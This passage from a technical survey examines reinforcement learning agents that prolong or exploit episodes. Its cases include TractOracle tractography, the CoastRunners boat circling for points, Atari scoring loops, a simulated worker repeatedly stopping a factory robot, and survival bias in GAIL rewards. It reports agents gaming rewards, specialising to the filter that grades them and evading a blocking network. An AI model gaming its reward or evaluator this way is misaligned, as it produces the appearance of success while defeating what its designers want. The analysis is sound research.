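The agent traced far fewer false connections but covered somewhat less of the true bundles. The F1 score, which combines coverage and precision by volume, hardly changed, at 57.0% against 57.4%. The overall volume of the reconstruction was therefore about as accurate as before, and the improvement was in where individual streamlines went.

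The test favours the new system. The oracle learned from labels that the Tractometer had assigned to streamlines in the same synthetic brain, so the agent trained against an approximation of the tool that later graded it.

The results on TractoInferno, a collection of scans of real people, give some idea of how much this matters. The oracle was trained on labels from a program called Recobundles. When Recobundles was also used for grading, TractOracle produced 25.0 million plausible streamlines from the test scans and Track-to-Learn 9.3 million, with the same number of seeds. With extractor_flow, a separate set of anatomical rules, as the grader, the totals were 55.8 million and 46.1 million. TractOracle's lead shrank from 169% to 21% when the grader had played no part in training.

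### Whether the bonus or the stopping rule does the work

TractOracle uses a discount factor of 0.95. If each step, including the last, gives a reward of 1, the break-even bonus is 19, almost twice the system's bonus of 10. An agent that could keep taking well-aligned steps and still collect the bonus later would therefore do better to delay. A bonus of 10 would be enough only if each extra step gave a reward of less than about 0.53.

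An agent could also earn more reward by giving up the bonus. Finishing now earns at most 11, including the reward for the last step. An agent that continues without receiving the bonus exceeds that amount after 16 steps, or 12 mm at a step length of 0.75 mm.

The stopping rule changes this calculation by limiting how long an implausible path can continue. For the tracer two steps from the edge, leaving now earns 11.5 with the bonus, but turning back earns 17.5 if nothing interrupts it, so the bonus alone does not prevent the loop. If the rule stops the path as soon as the turn is complete, turning back earns only 2.8, and leaving is much better. Without the bonus, leaving would earn 1.95, which is less than even a loop stopped at that point would earn.

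In this example, leaving is the better choice only when both parts are present. Even if the rule lets the tracer run for up to 17 steps after the turn, leaving still earns more.

All this assumes that the rule operates during training. Théberge, Descoteaux and Jodoin list it with the other conditions that end tracking, but *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (Levesque, Théberge and colleagues, 2025) describes it as acting at inference, when the trained agent is in use. A rule that acted only at inference would remove bad paths from the output without changing the agent's incentive to trace them.

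The comparison with Track-to-Learn does not show how much each part contributed, because TractOracle introduced both at once and changed other settings too. Levesque and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.75 and an input of the last 4 directions for Track-to-Learn, compared with 0.95 and the last 100 for TractOracle. The longer history may itself matter, because an agent that receives only four past directions has little information about the overall shape of its path. At Track-to-Learn's discount factor, the break-even bonus would have been 3, so a bonus of 10 would have been well above it.

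A cleaner experiment would train four versions with the same input and discount factor: one with the bonus, one with the rule, one with both and one with neither.

### Longer training and a retrained scorer

Levesque and colleagues are blunter than the earlier papers about the problem with the original reward. They say that needlessly long streamlines often led to a significant number of false positives.

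The simplest of several extensions to TractOracle was to train it for longer. Training for 3,000 rounds instead of 1,000 raised valid connections on ISMRM2015 from 88% to 91% but lowered overlap from 48% to 35%. A version that used a newer learning algorithm, CrossQ, reached 92% valid connections and 33% overlap.

The researchers report that longer training produced no instability or evidence of reward hacking, but the fall in overlap makes that hard to accept without qualification. They suggest that overlap falls because agents learn to avoid the edges of bundles, where a wrong turn can end tracking early and forfeit later reward. This is another form of the incentive to prolong an episode, and it remains because TractOracle still rewards alignment at every step. The share of valid connections does not reveal the problem, since an agent can score well by laying many streamlines along the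 same safe central route. The oracle could also contribute if it scores central paths higher than unusual ones near the edge, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

In another extension, which they call iterative reward training, Levesque and colleagues retrained the oracle as the agent learned. The oracle had learned only from streamlines that conventional programs produced. The agents' streamlines have different shapes, so the oracle's scores for them could become less accurate during training. The agent first trains until its progress levels off, after 150 to 200 rounds. It then traces about 250,000 streamlines in five randomly chosen brains, and an anatomical filtering program labels each streamline as plausible or implausible. The oracle trains on the enlarged set of labels, the agent trains for another 50 rounds with the updated oracle, and the cycle repeats. The oracle's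 accuracy on the agent's streamlines rose steadily during training.

This brought no advantage on ISMRM2015, where the retrained version had 89% valid connections, compared with 91% for the same amount of training with a fixed oracle. The results on scans of real people were less clear-cut. The table shows how many streamlines in TractoInferno, in millions, each of three filtering programs accepted when the training labels came from RecobundlesX, a version of Recobundles.

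| | RecobundlesX (used in training) | extractor_flow | Verifyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track-to-Learn | 9.2 | 12.4 | 84.3 |
| TractOracle, 1,000 rounds | 20.8 | 21.0 | 103.7 |
| TractOracle, 3,000 rounds | 21.6 | 12.8 | 93.0 |
| TractOracle, 3,000 rounds, retrained oracle | 33.4 | 15.3 | 104.7 |

Retraining the oracle produced 55% more accepted streamlines than keeping it fixed for the same number of rounds, by the standard used in training. When scored with extractor_flow, however, the agent with the least training did best, and 3,000 rounds with a fixed oracle removed nearly all of the advantage over Track-to-Learn.

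The same thing happened when extractor_flow supplied the labels instead. Retraining raised the extractor_flow count slightly, from 24.4 to 24.9 million, while the RecobundlesX count fell from 29.8 to 13.6 million. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that agents specialise in the rules of the filter used to train them, but add that the other filters' counts also rise in most cases.

Retraining the oracle looked better in a test on new data. Agents trained on TractoInferno traced fibres in Penthera-3T, a set of scans from 12 healthy people. RecobundlesX accepted 22.2 million streamlines from the agent with a retrained oracle, 14.0 million from the agent with a fixed one and 8.1 million from Track-to-Learn. But when agents trained on the Human Connectome Project collection traced fibres in TractoInferno, TractOracle with 1,000 rounds had 5.4 million accepted streamlines, fewer than Track-to-Learn's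 7.7 million.

The oracle weakens the link between reward and length, but it gives the agent a new proxy to exploit: the output of a single filtering program. The researchers propose training a future oracle on the combined votes of several filters, so that the agent would gain less reward from exploiting the quirks of any one filter.

### Keeping the original reward

The original reward is still in use. *TractRLFusion* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained three agents on it with different algorithms and then combined them, adding no bonus for reaching the right place. An episode ends when the path exceeds the usual limits on length or bending, or when it leaves a region drawn around the tract the agent is meant to trace.

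The discount factors were 0.5 for DDPG, 0.776 for an algorithm called TD3 and 0.89 for SAC. The agent with the highest discount factor often had the most overreach. On the cingulum, a long curved tract, SAC's overreach in the TractoInferno scans was 56%, compared with about 30% for the other two. SAC also covered more of the true tract. A higher discount factor could explain both results by encouraging longer tracking, but Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's greater exploration, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. On the corticospinal tract in another set of scans, however, DDPG had slightly more overreach than SAC.

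The researchers combined the agents by training a GPT-style network to predict the agents' next steps from examples of their paths. On the TractoInferno scans, the combined system scored about one or two percentage points higher than the best single agent for agreement with the reference tracts.

The training data also gives this method a preference for longer paths. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography*, Joshi's thesis, describes an earlier version of the system that learned from a single agent. Half of the example paths for each brain were chosen because they were the longest available. The network also takes a target return as input, which the thesis sets at 300 because the longest example had 292 steps and a step can earn at most 1. The network therefore starts every path with a target higher than the reward any of its examples could have earned. Joshi chose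 300 after trying targets from 100 to 600.

Much of the protection against wrong paths comes from outside the reward. The region around the tract limits how far an agent can wander, and after tracking, a filter removes streamlines that do not resemble the tract in a standard atlas. The thesis compares regions taken directly from the atlas with regions that a separate network fitted to each person's brain. On the cingulum, the fitted region reduced overreach from 80% to 32% and raised overlap from 45% to 55%. On the pyramidal tract, where the atlas region had been too tight, the fitted region raised overlap from 30% to 67% and overreach from 6% to 25%.

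These restrictions suit a surgeon who wants to see one known tract, but they are less useful for mapping a whole brain, where the program must identify which of many possible routes are real. Joshi and colleagues left TractOracle out of their comparison because it starts tracking from the border between white and grey matter, so their results do not show whether confining an agent to the right region works better than rewarding it for a plausible path.

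## Navigation, racing and walking: circling, lingering and standing still

A fibre tracer prolongs an episode by drawing a longer path. Agents that ride, race, walk or work near people have done it in other ways. Some circle past the same rewards repeatedly, some linger near a goal without reaching it, and some stand still because moving could end the episode.

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Researchers noticed odd behaviour while working on something else and changed the reward without studying it further. But two of the studies below trained otherwise similar agents with different rewards. One used a simulated worker to test a factory robot, and the other trained a self-riding bicycle.

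### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away, learning both tasks at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

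Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer and then takes it back, so each lap earns about 100. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, ten laps earn about as much as riding all the way there, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

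Circling at the start was still not the best policy under such a reward. A lap is 314 metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, while riding straight at the goal earns 1. The agent would have done better to ride nearly all the way to the goal and circle next to it. Randløv and Alstrøm say the agent also circled because a bicycle is physically very stable on circles of a certain size, so an agent still learning to balance could collect reward on a curve with little risk of falling.

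The obvious fix is to deduct as much for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as it gains for each metre towards it. The rewards over each lap then add up to zero, as potential-based shaping guarantees for any loop. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got a bicycle to the goal, using one neural network for balance and another for steering, and warned that such reward functions have to be designed "with great care". Their account of the circling is an anecdote about an early trial, not a controlled comparison.

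A Lego Mindstorms robot exploited a similar gap in 2004. Its designers rewarded it for staying on a marked path. Because it could only go forward, turn left or turn right, they expected it to follow the path to the end. Instead, the robot combined its turns to zigzag slowly backwards, so it could drive along the first straight stretch over and over. Its sensors were too limited for the designers to base the reward on its position, so they added a reward for choosing to go forward.

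### The race boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of circling, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

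The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after it hit them. It turned in a large circle, timing its laps to knock over each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI also reports that the score was higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. This comparison is more important because it shows that circling was better than finishing under the given reward, so the agent had not simply failed to learn to race.

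DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards its goal, and explains that such rewards can change the best policy if they are not potential-based. That is right mathematically, but the points were the game's own score rather than something OpenAI added to help the agent learn. A designer can therefore create a loop that earns reward just by adopting a score that somebody else made for human players, who mostly want to finish the race anyway.

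OpenAI suggested three remedies. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. It could learn from human feedback on its episodes, and even a small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. It could also learn from many similar games that races usually reward finishing. The article does not report testing any of these on CoastRunners, and it warns that the third could go wrong, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never serious.

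The CoastRunners case is famous, but it involves one agent in one game, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as cautionary tales. Of the 26 cases in their own collection, 16 had not been documented before. Such cases prove that an agent can learn to loop, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely write about agents that complete the task as intended.

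### Scoring loops in Atari games

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained two agents, Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN, on 61 Atari games. In some games, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small reward continuously and spent the whole of training on it. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent kept taking the same bonus until time ran out. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

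Their use of reward clipping probably made loops more attractive. Atari scores vary enormously from game to game, so researchers often clip every reward to between −1 and 1. A large reward is then worth no more than a small one. In Bowling, for example, ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

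Clipping has the same effect on any bonus for completing a level. If the bonus counts as 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the break-even formula gives a threshold of 0.01 per step. A loop that gives one point every 100 steps is then worth about as much as the bonus. The agent would still do better to move on if it had learned that the next level offered more points, but an agent that never leaves the first level can't learn this. Toromanoff and colleagues say the Kangaroo agent failed to leave its first level mainly because it explored too little, and suggest that clipping might have made the problem worse.

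They also measured how much scores depend on the time limit. Earlier studies had capped a game at either 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so its score is roughly six times higher with the longer cap. Rainbow-IQN beat the human world record in four games without a cap, one with a 30-minute cap and none with a 5-minute cap.

The researchers therefore recommend letting games run for up to 100 hours and ending them sooner only if five minutes pass without any reward. This rule ends games that freeze because of a bug and games in which the agent does nothing, but it doesn't end the loop in Bank Heist, because an agent that keeps collecting the same bonus never goes five minutes without a reward. The old caps would at least have ended the loop after half an hour.

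The comparison of time limits is controlled, but the evidence about the loops is observational. Toromanoff and colleagues did not train the same agents without clipping to see whether the loops disappeared, and for most games they had only one training run per agent.

In another Atari game, Road Runner, agents have prolonged their scoring by getting killed near the end of the first level so that they can play it again. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a second network on human examples to block these deaths. The agent learned to get killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the network made mistakes. Blocking the deaths did not remove the reward for them, so the agent still gained whenever the block failed.

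### Lingering near a robot

A lingering agent stays near a source of reward without finishing its task, as the satellite did when it hovered outside its docking corridor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone that earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) provide the best experimental evidence in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*. They wanted to find flaws in how a mobile robot avoids people as it carries parts around a car factory. Their agent chose how fast a simulated worker walked and how sharply the worker turned, to find movements that led to a collision. The robot's controller predicted the worker's path and steered around it. In two of the three versions they tested, the robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it when someone came within 1.25 or 2 metres.

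At every time step, the researchers calculated a risk score:

- from 100 to 200 for a collision, depending on the speeds of the worker and the robot
- e⁻ᵈ if the robot was moving and the two were a distance d apart, which is 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.14 at 2 metres
- 0 otherwise, for instance when the robot had stopped at a distance

They turned this score into a reward in two ways. In the first, the agent received the current risk score on every step. In the second, it received a reward only on the last step, equal to the highest risk score of the episode.

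With the per-step reward, the worker often learned to walk in front of the robot, which triggered an emergency stop, and then to step back out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again. It had to step back because a stopped robot produces no reward. It repeated this until the episode reached its 30-second limit. In some runs the behaviour completely stalled the simulation. The researchers added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's range for a long time without a collision, but this reduced the problem without eliminating it.

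A collision bonus much larger than the return from lingering can still fail to prevent lingering if the agent can't reliably cause a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying 1 metre from a moving robot forever would return only 37, while a collision would earn at least 100. An agent that could cause a collision whenever it wanted should therefore do so. But the robot was built to avoid collisions. If an attempt at a collision worth 100 succeeds less than 37% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, lingering has the higher expected return.

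The maximum reward removed the incentive to linger, because a second near miss adds nothing to the return unless it is more dangerous than the first. Near misses still earn up to 1, which gives the agent some guidance before its first collision. Huck and colleagues found no reward hacking in any run with this reward, and the runs were also much faster. The table shows average runtimes in hours and minutes.

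| Starting positions | Scanner range | Per-step reward | Maximum reward | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | none | 47:47 | 33:49 | 29% |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 42:13 | 34:23 | 19% |
| Crossing | 2 m | 47:50 | 25:34 | 47% |
| Overtaking | none | 52:51 | 37:24 | 29% |
| Overtaking | 1.25 m | 77:45 | 34:57 | 55% |
| Overtaking | 2 m | 50:16 | 19:41 | 61% |
| Head-on | none | 64:43 | 52:40 | 19% |
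| Head-on | 1.25 m | 77:03 | 42:47 | 44% |
| Head-on | 2 m | 48:44 | 28:28 | 42% |

(For crossing with the 2-metre scanner, the paper prints a saving of 45.4%, but its own runtimes give 46.6%.)

Over all nine settings, the maximum reward cut total runtime by 39%. The reduction was 46% when the robot had a scanner and 25% when it did not. This difference is what one would expect if stopping and restarting the robot caused much of the delay, since that trick needs a scanner. But runtime is only an indirect measure of lingering, and the researchers don't report how many episodes involved it.

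The comparison was controlled, as both versions used the same learning algorithm, starting positions and robot, with three runs in each setting. Tests with the maximum reward found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, while tests with the per-step reward did so in 19. The variety of collisions barely increased. Of 78 possible combinations of setting and collision type, tests with the maximum reward found 62, those with the per-step reward 61 and random walking 59. Huck and colleagues stress that they tested only one system and do not claim that their findings hold generally.

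Moving the reward to the end of an episode can cause a different problem if the agent decides when the episode ends. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate software screens by clicking, and to choose a "complete" action when finished. The reward depended mainly on the final turn. Early in training, one model found it could skip to "complete" without learning the clicks that solve the task. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose rapidly. The researchers solved this by giving the model fewer kinds of action. The simulated worker had no such shortcut, because its final reward depended on how much danger it had created.

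### Knocking the tower down to postpone the end

In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (Anca, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot arm trained to stack three cubes delayed the end of its task by undoing its own work. The arm received a bonus for completing the tower and a one-time bonus for each cube it placed correctly. On every step, it received penalties that grew with the distance from the cubes to their targets and from the gripper to the cubes. Training began with one cube and added another whenever the arm succeeded 90% of the time.

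With two cubes, the episode was supposed to end when both were in place. The arm learned to place the first cube and then push it aside with the second, which kept the episode going.

This is surprising because the rewards on ordinary steps were negative, which should have encouraged the arm to finish quickly. Anca and colleagues trace the problem to how their software collected experience. It updated the agent after a fixed window of steps, and if an episode finished early, a new one began within the same window. The cubes start far from their targets, so the first steps of a new episode carry heavy penalties. According to the researchers, the agent was maximising its reward over the window instead of the episode, and avoided those penalties by keeping the old episode going.

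The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The penalties in the next episode should have mattered only if the return carried over between episodes, as it did in the experiments of Burda and colleagues. Anca and colleagues say their task has an infinite horizon and early stopping, which would be consistent with a return that carries over, but they did not isolate the cause.

The researchers responded by increasing the bonuses for placing cubes and finishing the tower. When the bonuses were too large, the arm threw the cubes towards their targets without building anything. The researchers settled on 150. In a separate comparison of reward settings, an arm with bonuses of 15 learned to place one cube but made no further progress. The small bonus may not have made finishing worthwhile, but the researchers do not say whether this arm was delaying or had failed to learn.

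Another comparison tested the window itself. When the window and the episode limit were both 100 steps from the start, the arm placed two cubes correctly 90% of the time. When both increased from 50 to 100 steps as training moved from one cube to two, it succeeded only 67% of the time. Successful arms finished in 58 steps on average, so the longer window also covered more than one episode. A window that covers more than one episode is therefore not enough on its own to cause delay. The delay was observed during training, but there is no measurement of how often it happened before and after the bonuses increased.

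### Walkers that stand still

A simulated robot that is learning to walk can often prolong an episode most easily by standing still. In the standard walking tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the robot receives a survival bonus on every step until it falls. *Boosting Exploration in Actor-Critic Algorithms by Incentivizing Plausible Novel States* (2022) describes a version of the one-legged Hopper task in which this bonus is +1 per step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The robot also gets a reward for hopping in the right direction and a penalty for large actions. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode therefore earns a total reward of about 1,000.

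In the two-legged Humanoid task, the survival bonus is 5 per step, so standing still for a thousand steps earns about 5,000. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained walkers by making small random changes to a simple policy and moving it in the directions that raised the return. They report that survival bonuses led their method to policies that made the walkers stand still for a thousand steps.

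A robot that walks without falling does better than one that stands still, because it collects the same bonus plus a reward for moving, but this policy is hard to learn. Suppose walking adds 1 per step to the Humanoid's bonus of 5, but the robot has a 0.1% chance of falling on each step. It then lasts 632 steps on average and earns about 3,800, much less than the 5,000 for standing still. Walking earns more only when the chance of a fall drops below about 0.04% per step, or one fall in 2,600 steps. A robot that is still learning cannot walk that well, so its attempts to walk lower its return.

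Without the bonus, the same beginner earns 632 for walking and nothing for standing still, so even a clumsy attempt is an improvement. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they evaluated the finished policies, to keep their scores comparable with those of other methods. Their Humanoid then reached a score of 6,000, which requires real forward movement, after an average of about 143,000 episodes.

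They set the target at 6,000 because a Humanoid can score about 5,000 by standing still for a full episode, and a little more by falling forward at the very end. One earlier study had counted 2,500 as a success, which a robot can reach by standing still for half an episode. Another had used 5,280, only slightly more than the score for a full episode of standing.

The paper does not compare results with and without the bonus, so the evidence that it caused the standing still is the researchers' observation and the arithmetic. They suggest that other methods had less trouble because many algorithms train policies that act partly at random, which keeps the robot moving whether or not moving increases the reward. The bonus may have been added to help such policies stay upright, but policies with no randomness in their actions could get stuck standing still to collect it.

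Agents have also learned to do nothing in games without a survival bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues give the examples of Pitfall and Tennis, two Atari games in which random actions lose far more points than they gain. The agent learns to avoid playing, and in Tennis it never serves. Earlier, in 2013, a program by Tom Murphy VII that learned to play Nintendo games paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

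A more recent project shows that a survival bonus can also make almost no difference. *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in simulation to ride a bicycle and then used it on a real one. On each step, the agent received 1 for staying upright, up to 3 for matching a target speed and up to 5 for matching a target direction, minus penalties for large or jerky movements. An episode ended after 64 seconds, or sooner if the bicycle leaned more than 45 degrees. The researchers gave speed and direction more weight than survival so that the agent would not learn just to stand still.

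They then removed one reward at a time and retrained the agent:

| Reward | Episodes in balance | Direction error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.90% | 1.15° | 0.18 m/s |
| No survival bonus | 99.99% | 1.27° | 0.19 m/s |
| No reward for speed | 96.71% | 1.15° | 0.59 m/s |
| No reward for direction | 99.87% | 6.30° | 0.21 m/s |

Removing the survival bonus hardly changed anything, probably because the rewards for speed and direction are also positive on every step, so a bicycle that falls still loses up to 8 per step for the rest of the episode. Liu and colleagues found that the bonus mainly made training faster and more stable.

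The agent with no reward for speed comes closest to testing whether the bicycle would stand still. Its target speeds were between 2 and 3 metres per second, so a stationary bicycle would have had an error of at least 2. The actual error was 0.59, so the bicycle kept riding without a direct reward for it. This is probably because it stays upright only by steering, and even the fully trained agent needed a speed of about 1 metre per second to keep it up. Unlike a Humanoid, which can stand still safely, the bicycle falls over if it stops, so the survival bonus gives the agent a reason to keep moving.

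## Rewards learned from demonstrations or given by human trainers

In most of the cases so far, a designer wrote the reward as a formula. When nobody can write a good formula, an agent can learn its reward from recordings of an expert, or from a person who watches it and presses a key to approve or disapprove. Both methods usually produce a reward on every step, and the rewards can turn out mostly positive or mostly negative without anyone intending it.

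### A discriminator as the source of reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains two neural networks, the agent's policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for steps with a higher D, so it learns to act more like the expert. The discriminator then trains on the agent's latest attempts, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), dates from 2016.

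A formula has to turn D into a reward, and there are three common choices:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they favour steps that look like the expert's. But D lies between 0 and 1, so −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive. No reward is counted after the episode ends, so −log(1 − D) produces survival bias. Even a step that looks nothing like the expert's adds a little to the return, so the agent gains by staying in the episode. With log D, even an excellent step lowers the return, so the agent gains by ending the episode in any way it can, which is called termination bias. These two formulas therefore favour long or short episodes before the agent has learned anything from a demonstration.

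*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose these biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. In one task every step is worth +1, so the expert stays. In the other every step is worth −1, so the expert leaves as soon as it can. The researchers ran three public implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right, and the third did the opposite. Someone who tried only one implementation on one task could easily have concluded that it had learned from the expert, when it matched the expert only because of the sign of its reward.

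### Why a well-trained discriminator still rewards a loop

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states: A, B and a goal. The expert goes from A to B to the goal. The agent could instead go from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two sets of data. Half of the expert's steps go from A to B, and so do half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 for that step. The step from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never goes back from B to A, so D is 0 there. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69 for A to B, 1.10 for B to the goal and 0 for going back. The returns are:

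- expert's path: 0.69 + γ × 1.10
- detour: 0.69 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0.69 + γ³ × 1.10

The detour earns less than the expert's path only if

reward for A to B < (1 − γ²)/γ × reward for B to the goal

At γ = 0.99, the expert's path would have a higher return than the detour only if the reward for moving from A to B were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. It is 63%, so the detour has a return of 2.44 and the expert's path 1.78. With these rewards, the expert's path has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

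At γ = 0.99, further training would correct this only after about 900 trillion detours. An agent that makes more detours reaches the goal on a smaller share of its steps, which raises D and the reward for the final step. But that reward grows very slowly. It is log(n + 2) after n detours, and it would have to exceed 34 before finishing became the better choice.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar threshold for an expert's path of any length. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for every step the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the end can finish and earn R. It can also take a wrong step, return with a right one, and repeat this forever, which earns

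γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping earns at least as much as finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, or γ² + γ ≥ 1, which holds once γ reaches about 0.618. The length of the path doesn't matter because both plans share all the earlier steps. At γ = 0.99, looping earns almost 50 times as much as finishing. A real discriminator also gives some reward for wrong steps, which lowers the threshold.

### Results on a hopping robot and a robot arm

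To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained the simulated Hopper robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information from any demonstration. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that had directly copied the expert's actions. Standing still for a full episode earns about as much, so the agent may have learned little more than to stay upright. A researcher who saw only the score could mistake it for partial success at imitation.

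The same reward, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People demonstrated the movements with a virtual reality headset and a hand controller. With 600 demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn the task.

The researchers' own method, which learns a reward for the state after an episode ends, quickly learned to imitate the people. But the comparison may combine two changes. The pseudocode for their method uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be negative, and this could account for some of the improvement.

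### Learning a reward for what comes after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both biases to the convention of giving the absorbing state a reward of zero. They add this state, marked with a flag, to both the expert's data and the agent's data, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, the absorbing state appears only in the expert's data, so the discriminator gives it a high reward.

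In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator gives the absorbing state a D of 0.5. The agent then collects 0.69 on every step after the end, which is worth about 69 at γ = 0.99. Looping between A and B earns 0.69 only on every other step and is worth about 34, so finishing is now better. In principle, the total after the end can be added directly to the final reward, as r/(1 − γ) discounted by one step, but the researchers found this much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value gradually.

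This repair has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. Every input in the absorbing state except the flag is zero, so the state looks the same after a success and after a failure. An agent that fails therefore collects the same reward forever afterwards as one that completes the task. Only the rewards before the end can distinguish the two, and at γ = 0.99 the rewards after the end can outweigh them.

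Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid tasks. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door and a key, the episode ends only at the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. Another requires the agent to open a red door before a blue one, and ends when the blue door opens. The last has lava beside the route to the goal. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded, over 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

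| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

When the reward was −log(1 − D), episodes always ran to the time limit. Agents given a constant penalty per step solved the empty room without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode before the time limit. They never solved the task with the red and blue doors, where opening the blue door straight away ends the episode sooner.

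With four doors, agents trained with a learned reward after the episode's end succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as if they had opened a door at random. That fits the explanation that the learned reward could not distinguish the endings. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which learned more slowly than the alternatives, so incomplete training could also have lowered its scores.

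### Rewards of either sign

The formula in the last row of the table, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when a step looks more like the expert's and negative when it looks more like the agent's. Jena and colleagues call this a neutral reward. With an ideal discriminator that gives R for a right step and −R for a wrong one, the looping agent earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

This is negative at every discount factor, so it is always better to finish and earn R. Ending the episode early with a wrong step also earns less than following the expert to the end.

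The proof assumes that the agent can already take the expert's steps, which an untrained agent mostly can't do. If the agent takes the right step a fraction q of the time, its average reward per step is (2q − 1)R. This is negative when q is below one half, so the agent then gets more reward by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem in AIRL, an earlier imitation method with the same formula. An untrained agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so most of its early rewards are negative, and it learns to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

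*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) suggests that this can stop an agent from learning at all. The paper compares eight reward formulas on six standard control tasks. The table shows the scores for three of the formulas with five demonstrations, where 1 is about the expert's level. In the standard versions of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for a fixed number of steps, while the other four can end early, normally because the robot falls.

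| Task | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the bias from negative rewards is much more common. Their choice of tasks explains their results better. The sign of the reward makes almost no difference when episodes have a fixed length, and when episodes can end early, ending usually means failure, so survival bias helps. None of the six tasks resembles the robot arm task, in which a good agent finishes quickly.

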